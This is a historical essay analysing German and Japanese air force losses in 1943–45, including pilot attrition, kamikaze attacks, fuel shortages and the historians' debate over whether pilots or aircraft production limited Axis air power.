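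The night fighters still beat Bomber Command that winter, although their own crew losses ran at close to 15% in the first three months of 1944. By day the Germans also had a successful method. Twin-engined fighters fired rockets to break up the bomber formations, and single-engined fighters attacked the bombers that became separated. The method worked only beyond the point where the American escorts turned back, because the twin-engined aircraft were too slow to survive against them. As larger fuel tanks carried the escorts deeper into Germany, that area shrank.

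### Big Week and the losses of early 1944

By February 1944 the Eighth Air Force had several hundred P-51 Mustangs, single-engined fighters that could fly to Berlin and back with extra fuel tanks. Its new commander, James Doolittle, let his fighter pilots leave the bombers to attack German fighters wherever they found them.

During Big Week, from 20 to 25 February 1944, the Eighth Air Force and the Italy-based Fifteenth attacked the German aircraft industry. More than 1,000 bombers and 835 escorts flew in the first raid, and 21 bombers were lost. Later raids met more resistance. On the last day the Germans shot down 41 of 116 bombers from the Fifteenth. The two air forces lost 226 bombers and 28 fighters over the week.

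The bombing delayed German fighter production only briefly. It did far more damage by forcing German fighters to defend the factories. On 20 February American fighters caught 13 twin-engined Bf 110s from one unit and shot down 11 of them, while two other American fighters attacked the unit's airfield and damaged nine more. The Eighth Air Force kept up the pressure after Big Week. In March it flew over Germany on 23 days and made its first three large raids on Berlin, losing 69 bombers in one of them.

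Murray gives these monthly losses for the German fighter force, as shares of the aircraft and pilots on strength:

| Month | Fighters written off | Fighter pilots lost |
|---|---|---|
| November 1943 | 21% | almost 10% |
| December 1943 | 22.8% | 10.4% |
| January 1944 | 30.3% | 16.9% |
| February 1944 | 33.8% | 17.9% |
| March 1944 | 56.4% | almost 22% |

From April to June the Luftwaffe wrote off between 43% and just over 50% of its single-engined fighters each month. Pilot losses reached 25% in the worst month of the spring.

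If every pilot ran the same risk, the losses from January to March would have left 53% of those who began the year. January's pilot figure is the least certain, but the share remaining would rise only to 57% if January had been no worse than December.

In the first five months of 1944, the German fighter force lost 2,262 pilots from an average strength of 2,283, or 19.8% a month. At that rate, a group of 100 pilots falls to 80 after one month and 33 after five. Two-thirds of the pilots who were defending Germany at New Year were therefore dead, wounded or missing before the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June. Some of the wounded later returned, so the permanent loss was smaller.

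A fighter unit of about 25 pilots had five killed and six wounded in three days in mid-March. Its veterans may have been at less risk than its newcomers, as the studies of learning and selection suggest, but they could not avoid the fighting. Two wing commanders, with 102 and 161 victories, died that month.

The Eighth Air Force was losing bombers at a similar rate. In March it wrote off 349, or 23% of those on hand in its combat units, and each carried about ten men. Yet it had 75% more crews assigned in June than in March. Losing about a fifth of the force each month hurt the Eighth badly but was ruinous for the Luftwaffe, because only the Eighth could replace skilled crews with others of similar training.

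### Aircraft or pilots?

At the end of 1943, the German fighter force was closer to running out of aircraft than pilots. It had only 1,561 of its 2,244 authorised aircraft, and 1,095 of those were ready to fly. American bombing had helped cut the monthly supply of new and repaired fighters from 1,263 in July to 687 in December.

The force averaged 2,105 pilots during the year, many more than it had usable aircraft. Murray found that from 1942 usually less than 70% of German fighter and bomber pilots were fully operational. But 70% of 2,105 is still almost 1,500, compared with 1,095 usable fighters. An additional pilot would mostly have waited for an aircraft, so the number of aircraft limited the number of sorties that winter.

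Priest, by contrast, infers that aircraft stood idle for want of pilots, because in late 1943 the factories built on average 937 single-engined fighters each month while the schools graduated 273 fighter pilots. This comparison leaves out losses. The Luftwaffe lost about 250 fighter pilots a month in 1943, so 273 graduates roughly maintained their number. It lost far more aircraft than pilots, because a fighter could be wrecked in an accident or on the ground, or crash after its pilot had bailed out safely over Germany.

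In March 1944 the Luftwaffe was short of both aircraft and experienced pilots. Adolf Galland, the general in charge of fighters, told factory managers that he had put up only 250 fighters the day before. The Luftwaffe also ordered units to salvage damaged aircraft as quickly as possible. That month Galland appealed for experienced pilots from bomber and ground-attack units, especially men who could lead formations. More aircraft would have allowed more sorties, but the Luftwaffe had too few capable leaders to use them well.

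Fighter production then rose quickly as German industry dispersed its factories and a special staff took charge. Priest puts output at 25,285 fighters in 1944, up from 10,898 in 1943. Murray warns that official totals included repaired aircraft and that total airframe weight rose by only 24%. Even so, the increase removed much of the shortage that had limited the force at New Year.

The number of pilots did not collapse either, and its average from January to May was higher than in 1943. At the previous year's output of 273 a month, the schools could have sustained only about 1,400 pilots against a monthly loss of 19.8%. The average strength was 2,283, so the Luftwaffe must have found many more replacements by shortening courses and taking pilots from other units, but it could not find enough who had learned to fight.

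By July, with few exceptions, only the unit commanders in the German air fleet in France had more than six months of operational experience on fighters. Most of the other pilots had between eight and thirty days. The main limit had probably shifted from aircraft to combat-ready pilots during the spring, as production recovered and veterans were lost. Murray nevertheless thinks that aircraft production between 1940 and 1942 decided the battle for air superiority against Germany, and the historian Phillips O'Brien has since made a broader case for the importance of production.

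The shortage of pilots also limited what a better fighter could have done. Priest argues that Hitler's decision to build the Me 262 jet fighter as a bomber had a devastating effect on the air war. Murray doubts it mattered much. Engine trouble had already delayed the jet, factories delivered only 28 in June 1944 and 59 in July, and by then few pilots had the skill to use it well. By an American estimate, the resources Germany spent on the V-2 rocket and the pilotless V-1 could have built 24,000 fighters, but those fighters would have needed pilots too.

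### Fewer hours in the air

Until late in the summer of 1942, German pilots had at least as many training hours as British pilots. In 1943, by Priest's figures, a German pilot reached his unit with 160 hours, a British pilot with 360 and an American with 400. The gap was wider in operational aircraft, the types they would fly in combat. By the second half of the year, *Conclusion* reports, German pilots had a third as many hours in these aircraft as British pilots and a fifth as many as Americans.

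For years, the Luftwaffe had treated its training schools as a reserve. Priest describes commanders taking instructors and aircraft from them during the crises before the war, and again for the campaigns of 1940. When subordinates asked Hans Jeschonnek, the Luftwaffe's chief of staff, for more training during the war in Russia, he replied, "Let's beat the Russians first, then we can start training."

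The Luftwaffe took the most aircraft and instructors from its flying schools when the army needed supplies by air. It had few permanent transport units, so it drew on the schools that taught pilots to handle large aircraft and to fly by instruments. At Stalingrad, in the winter of 1942–43, 350 of the 850 aircraft in the airlift came from advanced flying schools. The Luftwaffe lost 488 aircraft in the operation, along with many experienced crews.

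According to *Attrition over the Reich*, this damaged only bomber and instrument training. That is more plausible than Priest's claim that it shut down aircrew training completely, which cannot have been true for long given how many pilots graduated in 1943. *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness*, an essay on the Luftwaffe's structural weaknesses, puts total aircrew output at 5,299 in 1942 and 12,164 in 1943, and attributes the increase to shorter flying courses.

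Losses rose along with output. One fighter wing, Jagdgeschwader 26, had 69 pilots killed in 1942, 149 in 1943 and 249 in 1944. Heavier fighting accounts for part of the rise, so the figures cannot show how many men died because of poor training.

Accidents are a clearer sign of its effects. In the first half of 1943 the fighter force lost as many aircraft to causes other than combat as it did to the enemy. At the end of January 1944 one unit sent 21 fighters on a second sortie against American bombers. It shot down two, but four of its aircraft went missing, three pilots bailed out, three fighters crashed on take-off and two more crashed or were damaged on landing. In twelve days that March, a night fighter unit lost two aircraft in combat and six because they ran out of fuel.

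Training was itself dangerous. By Priest's figures, 6,137 men were killed or went missing in German training units up to the end of 1943, about one in eight of all the aircrew killed or missing. A longer course exposes a pupil to that risk for more hours, but it may still save lives overall if it makes him less likely to crash or be shot down later. It also lets instructors remove pupils who are not fit for combat.

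Murray notes that surviving German veterans went on beating new Allied pilots, however many hours the newcomers had flown. But only eight of the 107 Germans credited with more than 100 victories had joined their squadrons after mid-1942. The Luftwaffe increasingly consisted of a few exceptional pilots and a large number who struggled to land safely. Most new German pilots no longer lived long enough to catch up by learning in combat.

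### Fuel

Fuel shortages reduced German pilot training from the late summer of 1942, and the Stalingrad airlift made the shortages worse. But the schools had more fuel in 1943, when German pilots fell far behind Allied pilots in training hours. The front's demand for replacements probably did more to shorten courses that year than the lack of fuel.

This changed in May 1944, when American bombers began a sustained attack on Germany's oil plants. Flying schools could move out of damaged classrooms or find other instructors, but they could not teach pupils to fly without fuel. By late summer they had no fuel left for training, even though increased fighter production had finally given them modern aircraft to replace their obsolete ones.

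Fuel shortages also limited operations. The He 177, Germany's long-delayed heavy bomber, reached the Eastern Front in some numbers in the summer of 1944, but the Luftwaffe lacked the fuel to use it for long.

German pilots were already so inexperienced that summer because of heavy losses and shortened courses. The oil attacks came too late to be the cause, since a pilot who had been flying in combat for eight to thirty days in July had done most of his training before May. The lack of fuel then prevented the Luftwaffe from training better pilots, even after its factories had recovered.

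Allied troops found large numbers of German aircraft on the ground at the end of the war. Priest attributes this mainly to the shortage of qualified pilots. By the last months, though, fuel was also short, and even qualified pilots could have done little with those aircraft without it.

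## Japan, 1942 to 1945: more pilots, less skill, and missions without return

The Japanese navy never ran out of pilots. It had 3,615 in January 1942, a month after it attacked Pearl Harbor, and 9,671 two years later. Japan had no separate air force, so the army and the navy each trained their own flyers, and the navy's served on its aircraft carriers and at many of its island bases. These figures come from Japan's official war history, in the English translation in Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN pilots and planes*, which also gives the time since the pilots had finished flying school:

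| Navy pilots, by years since flying school | Start of 1942 | Start of 1943 | Start of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years or more | 1,023 | 996 | 1,271 |
| Two to four years | 737 | 781 | 919 |
| Two years or less | 1,810 | 2,684 | 7,481 |
| Share with two years or less | 51% | 60% | 77% |

Almost all the growth came from beginners. The number of pilots with more than two years' experience rose from 1,760 to 2,190, while the whole force nearly tripled. There was about one experienced pilot for each beginner at the start of the war, and one for every three or four beginners by 1944.

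The table also gives a rough count of survivors, because a pilot with more than two years' experience at the start of 1944 must have graduated before 1942. Of the 1,810 pilots who were in their first two years when the war began, 919 remained two years later, or 51%. Of the 1,760 more experienced pilots, 1,271 remained, or 72%. Most of the others had probably died, though some will have left through injury or promotion. Inexperience may explain why novices died sooner, but senior pilots also held more of the jobs away from the fighting. Overall, the navy lost its original pilots at about 2% a month, compared with 11.7% a month for the German fighter force in 1943. The Japanese average includes instructors and crews in quiet areas, so front-line units must have lost men much faster.

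### What Midway cost

According to many accounts, Japan lost its best flyers in a single day, 4 June 1942, when American dive-bombers wrecked four of its carriers at the Battle of Midway. The Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II*, written for the US Navy in 1970, repeats this belief. It says the carrier Hiryu lost 130 of 150 flying personnel, and claims that very few of the experienced crews survived.

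The true number of dead was much smaller. Cox (2017), in *Battle of Midway*, counts 110 aircrew dead, 74 lost in the air and 36 aboard the ships. That is about 1.5% of the 7,264 pilots and observers the navy had in January. Observers navigated, aimed bombs and worked the radios. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) reported that destroyers rescued two-thirds of the pilots from the sunken carriers.

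The official history's monthly totals also indicate that most of the four carriers' aircrew survived. The whole navy lost 188 aircrew in June 1942, while those carriers alone had 248 aircraft, many of them with two or three seats.

At Midway, Japan lost four carriers that it could not replace in time. More than 700 of the carriers' aircraft mechanics died, equal to about 8% of the navy's maintenance men at the end of 1941.

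The carrier Zuikaku missed the Battle of Midway because it had lost too many flyers in the Coral Sea in May 1942. Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, recalled that the best available replacements needed weeks of practice just taking off from a carrier and landing on it.

### From the Solomons to Okinawa

The monthly losses, which appear to be deaths, show that most of the damage came after Midway:

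| Period | Main fighting | Navy aircrew lost | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 1942 | Coral Sea, Midway | 993 | 142 |
| August to December 1942 | Guadalcanal | 1,475 | 295 |
| 1943 | Solomon Islands, Rabaul | 3,638 | 303 |
| January to May 1944 | Central Pacific | 1,628 | 326 |
| June 1944 | Philippine Sea | 1,528 | 1,528 |
| July to September 1944 | Between major battles | 1,149 | 383 |
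| October 1944 | Leyte | 1,802 | 1,802 |
| November 1944 to March 1945 | Philippines, Iwo Jima | 2,738 | 548 |
| April 1945 | Okinawa | 1,510 | 1,510 |

American marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, in August 1942. The Japanese navy lost 460 aircrew that month, more than twice as many as in June. Most of the pilots who had attacked Pearl Harbor survived Midway, according to Cox, and died in the following months over Guadalcanal and the neighbouring islands.

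The navy's force of pilots and observers doubled during 1943, even though it lost 3,638 men. It must have added at least 12,100 that year, compared with about 4,400 in 1942. As in Germany, the newcomers had less training than the men they replaced.

The navy also used up its carrier crews by sending them to fight from land bases. In the autumn of 1943 it sent 173 aircraft from three carriers to help defend its base at Rabaul, north of the Solomons. In the two weeks to 11 November it lost half of the fighters, 85% of the dive-bombers and 90% of the torpedo bombers it had sent. Japan had begun building more carriers after Midway, but when these arrived it had no qualified air groups to put on them.

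The Japanese navy fought a carrier battle anyway, in the Philippine Sea in June 1944. By then every American naval aviator had two years of training and more than 300 flying hours before flying from a carrier in combat. The three Japanese air groups averaged six, three and two months of training. On 19 June they flew 373 sorties and lost 243 aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet* puts American losses in air-to-air combat that day at 15.

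Training was only part of the reason. The Americans had twice as many carrier aircraft, their radar detected the attackers up to 150 miles away, and they listened to the radio orders of the Japanese officer directing the attack. The next day 80 American aircraft crashed or came down in the sea after a long flight home in the dark, but many of their crews survived, and the US Navy could easily replace the aircraft.

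### Keeping the best pilots at the front

Japan went to war with a small number of very good naval pilots. They averaged about 700 flying hours, and about one in ten had already fought in China. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that Japan's leaders neglected to build a reserve because they expected a short war. The navy's aircraft reflected the same assumption. They were fast and had a long range, but they had little armour and fuel tanks that caught fire easily, so Japan often lost the crew along with the aircraft.

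The navy then kept its best pilots on the carriers, which Fuchida called the "crack-man policy". Some officers wanted to send experienced flyers to the schools as instructors, but early victories made the policy look right. It might have been right if the war had ended in 1942, but by the time the navy needed large numbers of new pilots, many of the men who could have taught them were dead.

Fuel for training also ran low as American submarines sank the tankers carrying oil from the conquered territories. Japan's stocks of oil products fell from 28 million barrels in 1941 to under 5 million in April 1945. The average experience of Japanese navy pilots had dropped to about 100 flying hours by the end of the war.

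The United States trained far more pilots, to a standard slightly below Japan's pre-war one, and sent whole squadrons and carrier air groups away from the front to rest. Rotation gave the schools experienced teachers, but American carriers often went into action with newcomers as a result. When the carriers first attacked Japan itself, in February 1945, half of their air groups had never been in combat. The carriers launched 2,761 sorties and lost 60 aircraft to the enemy and 28 to other causes, or about 3.2 aircraft per 100 sorties. The newcomers had enough training to survive their first battles, and they had better aircraft than their opponents.

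### A full establishment with too little skill

On 1 October 1944, three weeks before the invasion of the Philippines, the Japanese navy had 21,681 aircrew, of whom 9,999 were pilots. On paper, the aircrew total was 100.8% of the navy's authorised strength of 21,507.

Fewer than half of them were ready to fight. Among the regular officers, petty officers and sailors, who made up 94% of the total, only 37% counted as operational or as instructors. The lower of the two operational grades required only a little more than six months' service after graduation. One category of front-line air groups had 1,695 men for 1,530 aircrew places, but only 676 of them were fully operational and the other 1,019 still needed training.

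The mix of ranks had also changed, and the navy was short of the long-serving men who would normally have led and taught the rest. Special duty officers, who had risen from the ranks after long service, filled only 246 of their 2,009 posts, and warrant officers filled 1,000 of 2,457. The navy had 5,582 regular officers for 2,883 posts, but only 1,022 of them were operational.

The number of serviceable aircraft limited how many sorties the navy could fly. The six main air fleets and carrier forces had 790 of the navy's main class of fighter, but only 473 of these could fly. They had 1,261 pilots for them, of whom 731 were operational and the rest needed more training. That left about three operational pilots for every two usable fighters. But more sorties by pilots of this standard would mostly have meant more losses, so the lack of skill limited what the force could achieve.

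Many aircraft were unserviceable because the navy had too few people to repair them. At the end of 1941 it had 80% of the maintenance men it needed. Two years later it had 59%, a shortfall of more than 11,500 men, although it had filled 95% of its flying posts. It had expanded its flying force faster than its ground crews. More mechanics alone would not have solved the problem, because spare parts were also scarce and had to travel thousands of miles by sea under American attack.

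### Giving up the return flight

On 25 October 1944, off the Philippine island of Leyte, Japanese pilots deliberately crashed bomb-laden Zero fighters into American escort carriers. One hit the St. Lo and set off the bombs and torpedoes on its hangar deck, and the ship sank within an hour. The Japanese navy called the units that flew these missions kamikaze, or "divine wind", after the typhoon that wrecked a Mongol invasion fleet in 1281.

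By this stage ordinary attacks on American carriers were close to suicidal. The share of Japanese aircraft lost per attack sortie rose from 8% at Pearl Harbor to 42% in the Coral Sea, 60% at Midway and 65% in the Philippine Sea. At a loss rate of 65%, a pilot flies about one and a half sorties on average, including the one on which he is lost. A pilot who made a suicide attack therefore gave up about half a sortie for a much better chance of hitting a ship. An army general who supervised the design of a piloted bomb said after the war that such tactics were "scientifically more efficient" against overwhelming strength.

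Takijiro Ohnishi, the admiral in charge, chose regular pilots from one of the better squadrons for the first suicide attacks. He had perhaps 30 serviceable Zeros in the Philippines, and he hoped to put American flight decks out of action long enough for Japanese warships to reach the invasion fleet. That plan failed within days, but the attacks continued. The navy soon began keeping its trained fighter pilots for escort duty and giving the suicide missions to men with 30 to 50 flying hours.

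The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) compared the two kinds of attack over the same seven months, counting only aircraft that came within range of ships' guns:

| October 1944 to April 1945 | Suicide aircraft | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Within range of ships' guns | 784 | 2,152 |
| Hits on ships | 216 | 58 |
| Hits per aircraft | 27.6% | 2.7% |
| Aircraft lost per hit | 3.6 | 6.1 |

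The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of suicide attacks, because some of the other aircraft were only scouting or harassing. The Center for Naval Analyses estimates that suicide attacks were seven to ten times as effective per sortie.

The last row leaves out aircraft that American fighters shot down on the way in. Counting them makes the difference much larger. If fighters stop half of all attackers, which is close to the study's estimate for suicide aircraft, about 7 aircraft are lost for each hit in suicide attacks, compared with about 43 in ordinary attacks.

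The advantage of suicide attacks depended on Japan's heavy losses. A conventional pilot who survived could attack again, and at a hit rate of 2.7% he would have scored more hits over his career than a suicide pilot if his loss rate had been below about 10% per sortie. American carrier pilots usually faced a lower loss rate and had no reason to consider such tactics. Even for Japan, this comparison measures only hits per pilot, not whether those hits could change the outcome of the war.

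### What the suicide attacks achieved

The Center for Naval Analyses gives these totals for the two main campaigns, including attacks by the army, which flew almost half of the sorties at Okinawa:

| | Philippines | Okinawa |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide sorties | 650 | 1,900 |
| Hits and damaging near misses | 174 | 279 |
| Share of sorties | 27% | 15% |
| Ships sunk | 22 | 23 |

In ten months, kamikaze attacks caused nearly half of the damage incidents that US warships suffered in the whole Pacific war, and about a fifth of the sinkings. A hit put a large carrier out of action for more than four weeks on average. According to the 6th Bomb Group, an American bomber unit, the United States also diverted 2,000 heavy bomber sorties from Japanese cities and industry to kamikaze airfields. But the attacks did not stop the landings at Leyte and Okinawa, and they sank nothing larger than an escort carrier,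 partly because most of the aircraft carried bombs too small to sink a bigger ship.

About 2,500 Japanese navy flyers died in these attacks. The study suggests that at least as many army flyers died, which looks too high given the 850 army suicide sorties it counts at Okinawa. Ordinary missions were killing flyers almost as fast. The navy's worst month of the war for aircrew deaths was October 1944, when the suicide attacks had just begun.

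Recent recruits bore a growing share of the losses. In January 1944 the navy had only 1,012 flying officers, including reservists. By April 1945 it had 5,944 reserve officers alone, so nearly all of them must have been new. Reserve officers made up 1.5% of the naval aircrew killed in the Philippine Sea operation and a third of those killed at Okinawa. The first suicide pilots may have been genuine volunteers, but early in 1945 the high command ordered all the armed forces to emphasise suicide tactics. The U.S. Navy's *Suicide Attacks* (1945) repeats prisoners' accounts of commanders who "volunteered" whole squadrons.

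Skill still mattered on a mission that needed no return flight. In the first four months of suicide attacks, the Japanese sank a ship for every 14 aircraft that tried to crash into one, but from February to May 1945 they needed 27. American defences had improved, but the pilots were also less skilled. Many could not tell one type of ship from another, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Kikusui No. 5* describes a strong tendency to dive at the first ships they saw. These were usually the destroyers that the Americans had posted well out from Okinawa to give early warning. In the Philippines, 15% of the suicide aircraft that reached the fleet attacked carriers, compared with 3% at Okinawa. The pilots could rarely attack at night, when American fighters were weakest.

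The navy built a rocket-assisted glide bomb with a pilot inside, but it still needed trained crews because a twin-engined bomber had to carry the bomb to within about 20 miles of its target. On the weapon's first mission, on 21 March 1945, American fighters met 18 of these bombers some 50 to 60 miles from the fleet and shot down all of them, along with half of their 30 escorts. With each bomber, the navy lost the crew as well as the bomb's pilot, whereas a one-way attack drone carries no pilot.

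By the summer of 1945 the navy had 10,350 pilots, nearly three times as many as at the start of the war. Japan was holding about 5,350 army and navy aircraft, many of them slow trainers, ready for suicide attacks on an invasion fleet. Pilots were unlikely to run short because teaching a man to dive into a ship took so little time. The supply of aircraft was a more serious problem. Every attack used one up, and by one Japanese officer's account, half to four-fifths of the trainers and older types were unfit to fly at any given time.

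## Pilots or production: how historians have explained the defeat of the Axis air forces

### The missing fighters of 1944

German factories delivered 3,375 fighters in September 1944, more than in any other month of the war, yet the Luftwaffe had stopped being an effective opponent that spring. Investigators for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) followed the advancing armies into Germany to find out what bombing had achieved. They examined factory records and questioned the Luftwaffe's generals. They found that total aircraft output had risen from 15,596 in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944, but that only a minority of the new fighters ever appeared in combat. They had "no clear answer" about the rest. Some may have crashed between factory and front or burned on their airfields. Others may have stood idle for lack of petrol or pilots, and a few may have existed only in inflated statistics.

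In 1945, people who had studied or fought the air war already disagreed about why Germany lost it. Sabin quotes the survey's conclusion that the falling quality of German pilots was "the most important single cause" of the Luftwaffe's defeat. Luftwaffe officers whose testimony appears in EUCMH's *Bf 109s in Wiener Neustadt Airplane factory* (2022) blamed the bombing of the fuel industry for the whole German collapse. They said the synthetic fuel Germany was making in March 1944 would have supplied the army, a defensive air war and a generous training programme.

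### O'Brien's case

The historian Phillips O'Brien argued in *How the War was Won* (2015) that Allied aircraft and ships destroyed over half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached a battlefield. On this view, neither the famous land battles nor any single air battle decided much.

O'Brien starts from what each country spent its war effort on. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, put O'Brien's figures beside his own for the Soviet Union:

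| Country | Period | Air and naval share of weapons output |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1944 | 83.2% |
| United States | last quarter of 1943 | 73.7% |
| Germany | July 1944 | 65.2% |
| Britain | December 1943 | 65.1% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 32.8% |

These shares leave out merchant ships. They are shares of value, except Britain's, which are shares of workers. Tanks made up a small part of the German total. Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten days of heaviest fighting at Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943, and built more than 12,000 that year. Fitzgerald-Black, in *#BookReview*, cites O'Brien's estimate that the tanks lost at Kursk were worth 0.2% of the year's armaments.

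O'Brien then follows the aircraft through three stages at which a country could lose them without a fight.

The first stage comes before production. Factories build fewer aircraft when they are bombed or have to move into tunnels or forests, far from their suppliers. In passages from *How the War Was Won* copied into a reader's notes, O'Brien estimates that Germany lost five to six thousand aircraft in this way in 1943. He also cites the survey's figure of 18,492 aircraft not built between July 1943 and December 1944, of which 14,353 were fighters. Deliveries of the Bf 109 fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, though the survey attributed part of the drop to bad weather, which delayed acceptance flights. American submarines did similar damage to Japan by sinking the ships that carried its raw materials.

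At the second stage, bombs destroy aircraft on the assembly line. O'Brien argues that the raid on Regensburg in August 1943 deprived Germany of far more aircraft than it lost at Kursk, where German records show about 200 lost in ten days. But one American bomber group lost nine of the 21 B-17s it sent to Regensburg, and Fitzgerald-Black objects that losses on such raids were "anything but efficient".

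The last stage is the flight to the front. O'Brien says in the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015) that by 1944 the Axis powers were losing a quarter of their new aircraft on their first deployment flights. He blames poor training, fuel shortages and shoddy manufacture. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024), a reader's long review of the book, describes what happened when the Luftwaffe sent its reserve of 800 aircraft to Normandy in June 1944. Many pilots who had flown only under expert ground control in Germany got lost and landed at the wrong airfields. Once Japan could no longer deliver aircraft to distant bases by carrier, half-trained pilots had to find small islands across open sea.

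This partly solves the survey's puzzle. The review gives American estimates of 15,327 German aircraft lost at the front in 1944 and about 15,000 lost elsewhere, together roughly three-quarters of the year's deliveries. The second figure also limits how large the losses in O'Brien's third stage could have been. According to the book, Germany and Japan lost "between one-quarter and one-half" of their output while deploying it. A quarter of German output in 1944 was about 10,000 aircraft, which is possible, but half was about 20,000, more than Germany's total estimated losses away from the front.

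Astral Codex Ten gives the highest Japanese figure, losses of up to 50% on the way to forward bases, but it also reports losses of 5% on one leg of the journey. At that rate, a group of aircraft would lose half its number only after about fourteen legs. The 50% must therefore describe the worst deliveries, or include aircraft that broke down at a stop and never went on.

### What losses outside combat can prove

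The Japanese navy's own totals appear to support O'Brien strongly. According to the official history translated by Nippon Rikukaigun, the navy lost 9,265 aircraft on operations during the war and about 16,950 outside them, the latter being more than half of the 32,377 it built. Alexander's review for the Royal Air Force, *How the War Was Won*, cites O'Brien's count for November 1942 to June 1944, when the navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat and 2,754 in it.

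But the winning side lost a similar share of its aircraft outside combat. The survey put American losses in the Pacific at about 27,000 aircraft, 8,700 of them on combat missions. That makes 68% outside combat, compared with 65% for the Japanese navy, and the American figure leaves out training crashes in the United States. Harrison notes that the Soviet Union, which also won its air war, lost half of its wartime combat aircraft in accidents. Flying in the 1940s was dangerous, so an air force that trained large numbers of pilots would lose many aircraft in crashes.

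A high share of losses from accidents is therefore weak evidence of collapse. The test is whether the country could replace the aircraft and men. British and American factories together built more than 300,000 aircraft from 1942 to 1944, so the United States could replace the 18,000 it lost in the Pacific to accidents and wear. Replacing 17,000 aircraft would have taken the Japanese navy about 13 months even at the wartime peak of production in September 1944, if it received half of the 2,572 aircraft that Japan built that month.

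German loss rates depend on what counts as a loss. Alexander reports that the Luftwaffe lost an average of 73% of its fighters a month in 1944, half of them outside combat. Sabin gives 44% for the first half of the year. The gap probably arises because Sabin excludes damaged aircraft and O'Brien's figure includes them. By either count, about half of the losses occurred outside combat, as in early 1943.

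### The replies

Harrison accepts much of O'Brien's argument but doubts that anyone can single out one decisive input, and concludes that the war "was decided everywhere at once". Aircraft, ships and infantry were partial substitutes, so a sensible government would have moved money from tanks to fighters if it did more good there, and stopped when the last million marks added as much fighting power in one place as in the other. At that point, no input was more decisive than the rest.

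That reasoning works for a budget planned over several years. It works less well for a single month of heavy losses, because Germany could not exchange spare fighters for trained pilots in July 1944. The reasoning also assumes that governments judged well, but German and Japanese leaders had clearly put too little into training for a long war.

Harrison also asks whether O'Brien, by measuring battles in equipment, undervalues the 800,000 men Germany lost at Stalingrad. The same objection applies to pilots. Statistics of weapons output do not include a pilot's year of training, so when a novice crashed into a hill on his way to the front, O'Brien's accounts record only the loss of the aircraft.

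Sabin reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from O'Brien's about aircraft factories. He was reviewing the work of Richard Overy, who had argued that Allied numbers decided the outcome by 1944. Overy wrote that more German production could only have reduced the odds from four to one to three to one, and that Germany would have lost at either. Sabin finds this too simple, because smaller forces fighting over their own territory had often done well, as the Luftwaffe had against British fighter sweeps over France in 1941 and 1942.

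Sabin argues that aircraft production was "not the key choke point" in 1944, because it rose fast enough to offset the losses, and that the real shortage was of skilled fighter pilots. Their training fell from about 260 hours early in the war to some 110 by mid-1944, and the novices then lost more fights and crashed more often. Sabin accuses O'Brien of "special pleading", along with Norman Davies, who had treated the Eastern Front as almost the whole story. Yet he attributes the Allied victory above all to a greater ability to replace both aircraft and trained aircrew.

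The number of unbuilt fighters offers a way to test the two positions. By the survey's estimate, bombing prevented Germany from building 14,353 fighters, or about 800 a month. At the end of 1943 Germany had roughly 400 more operational fighter pilots than usable fighters, so the first extra fighters would have gone straight into action. Even allowing for losses, the extra fighters would probably have closed that gap within a month or two. After that, they would have needed extra pilots, and in 1943 the schools were turning out only 273 fighter pilots a month. The losses before production that O'Brien describes hurt Germany most in the second half of 1943. By the following summer, they deprived it mainly of aircraft it could not have used well.

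### How one shortage caused another

Much of the disagreement over whether pilots or production explains the Axis defeat comes from historians classifying the same crashes differently. O'Brien counts them as equipment lost on deployment, while Sabin counts them as the result of poor training. Both are right, and it is more useful to ask why the training was poor.

Lack of fuel explains much of the decline in German pilot training, but only from May 1944, when American bombers began attacking the synthetic fuel plants. The plants made 175,000 tons of aviation petrol in April, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. In July, according to O'Brien, the Luftwaffe cut the training required of new pilots to about 100 hours, only 30 of them in aircraft as powerful as the fighters they would fly. Gerd von Massow, who ran German pilot training, later said that he had kept only the future instructors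 and the pupils who were partway through their training, and had given up "thousands and thousands" of others whom he could not train.

The fuel shortage also damaged machines. From August the Germans ran in each new aircraft engine for half an hour instead of two hours. Japan also saved petrol by shortening ground tests of engines, even for single-engined fighters that it sent out over the ocean.

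Heavy losses had already led the schools to shorten their courses before May 1944, so O'Brien's causal chain for that period has to include the fighting itself. Galland, the German fighter commander, recalled that a fighter pilot's monthly risk of death or serious injury rose from 5% in 1942 to 30% in 1944. Luftwaffe records support a rise but show a slightly lower peak, with pilot losses of 25% in the worst month of spring 1944.

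Japanese training suffered from both a lack of fuel and the rush for new aircrew, so the sinking of tankers cannot explain the loss of all 16,950 aircraft. Even with enough fuel, an expansion as fast as the navy's would have caused some crashes.

Pilot losses and fuel shortages also made each other worse. American bombers could return to an oil plant each time it reopened only because the Luftwaffe had already lost so many experienced pilots. The Americans and the RAF attacked Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, 22 times and held its output to an average of 9% of capacity. The loss of fuel then ended any chance of training new pilots who might have stopped the bombers.

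### Which input was scarce, and when

No single answer covers the whole war, or even one air force. The evidence supports these judgements about what limited operations at particular times:

| Air force and period | Binding constraint | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RAF Fighter Command, August–September 1940 | Combat-ready pilots | 17 per squadron at the end of August, against 26 intended |
| Luftwaffe in Russia, autumn 1941 | Maintenance and supply | About 1,000 aircraft serviceable by early September, from 2,800 in June |
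| US Eighth Air Force, autumn 1943 and spring 1944 | Bomber crews | Fewer available crews than operational bombers |
| German day fighters, winter 1943–44 | Aircraft | 1,095 usable fighters for almost 1,500 operational pilots |
| German day fighters, late spring and summer 1944 | Combat-ready pilots | Production recovering while most pilots in France had 8 to 30 days' experience |
| Luftwaffe, from late summer 1944 | Fuel | No petrol left for training, and little for operations |
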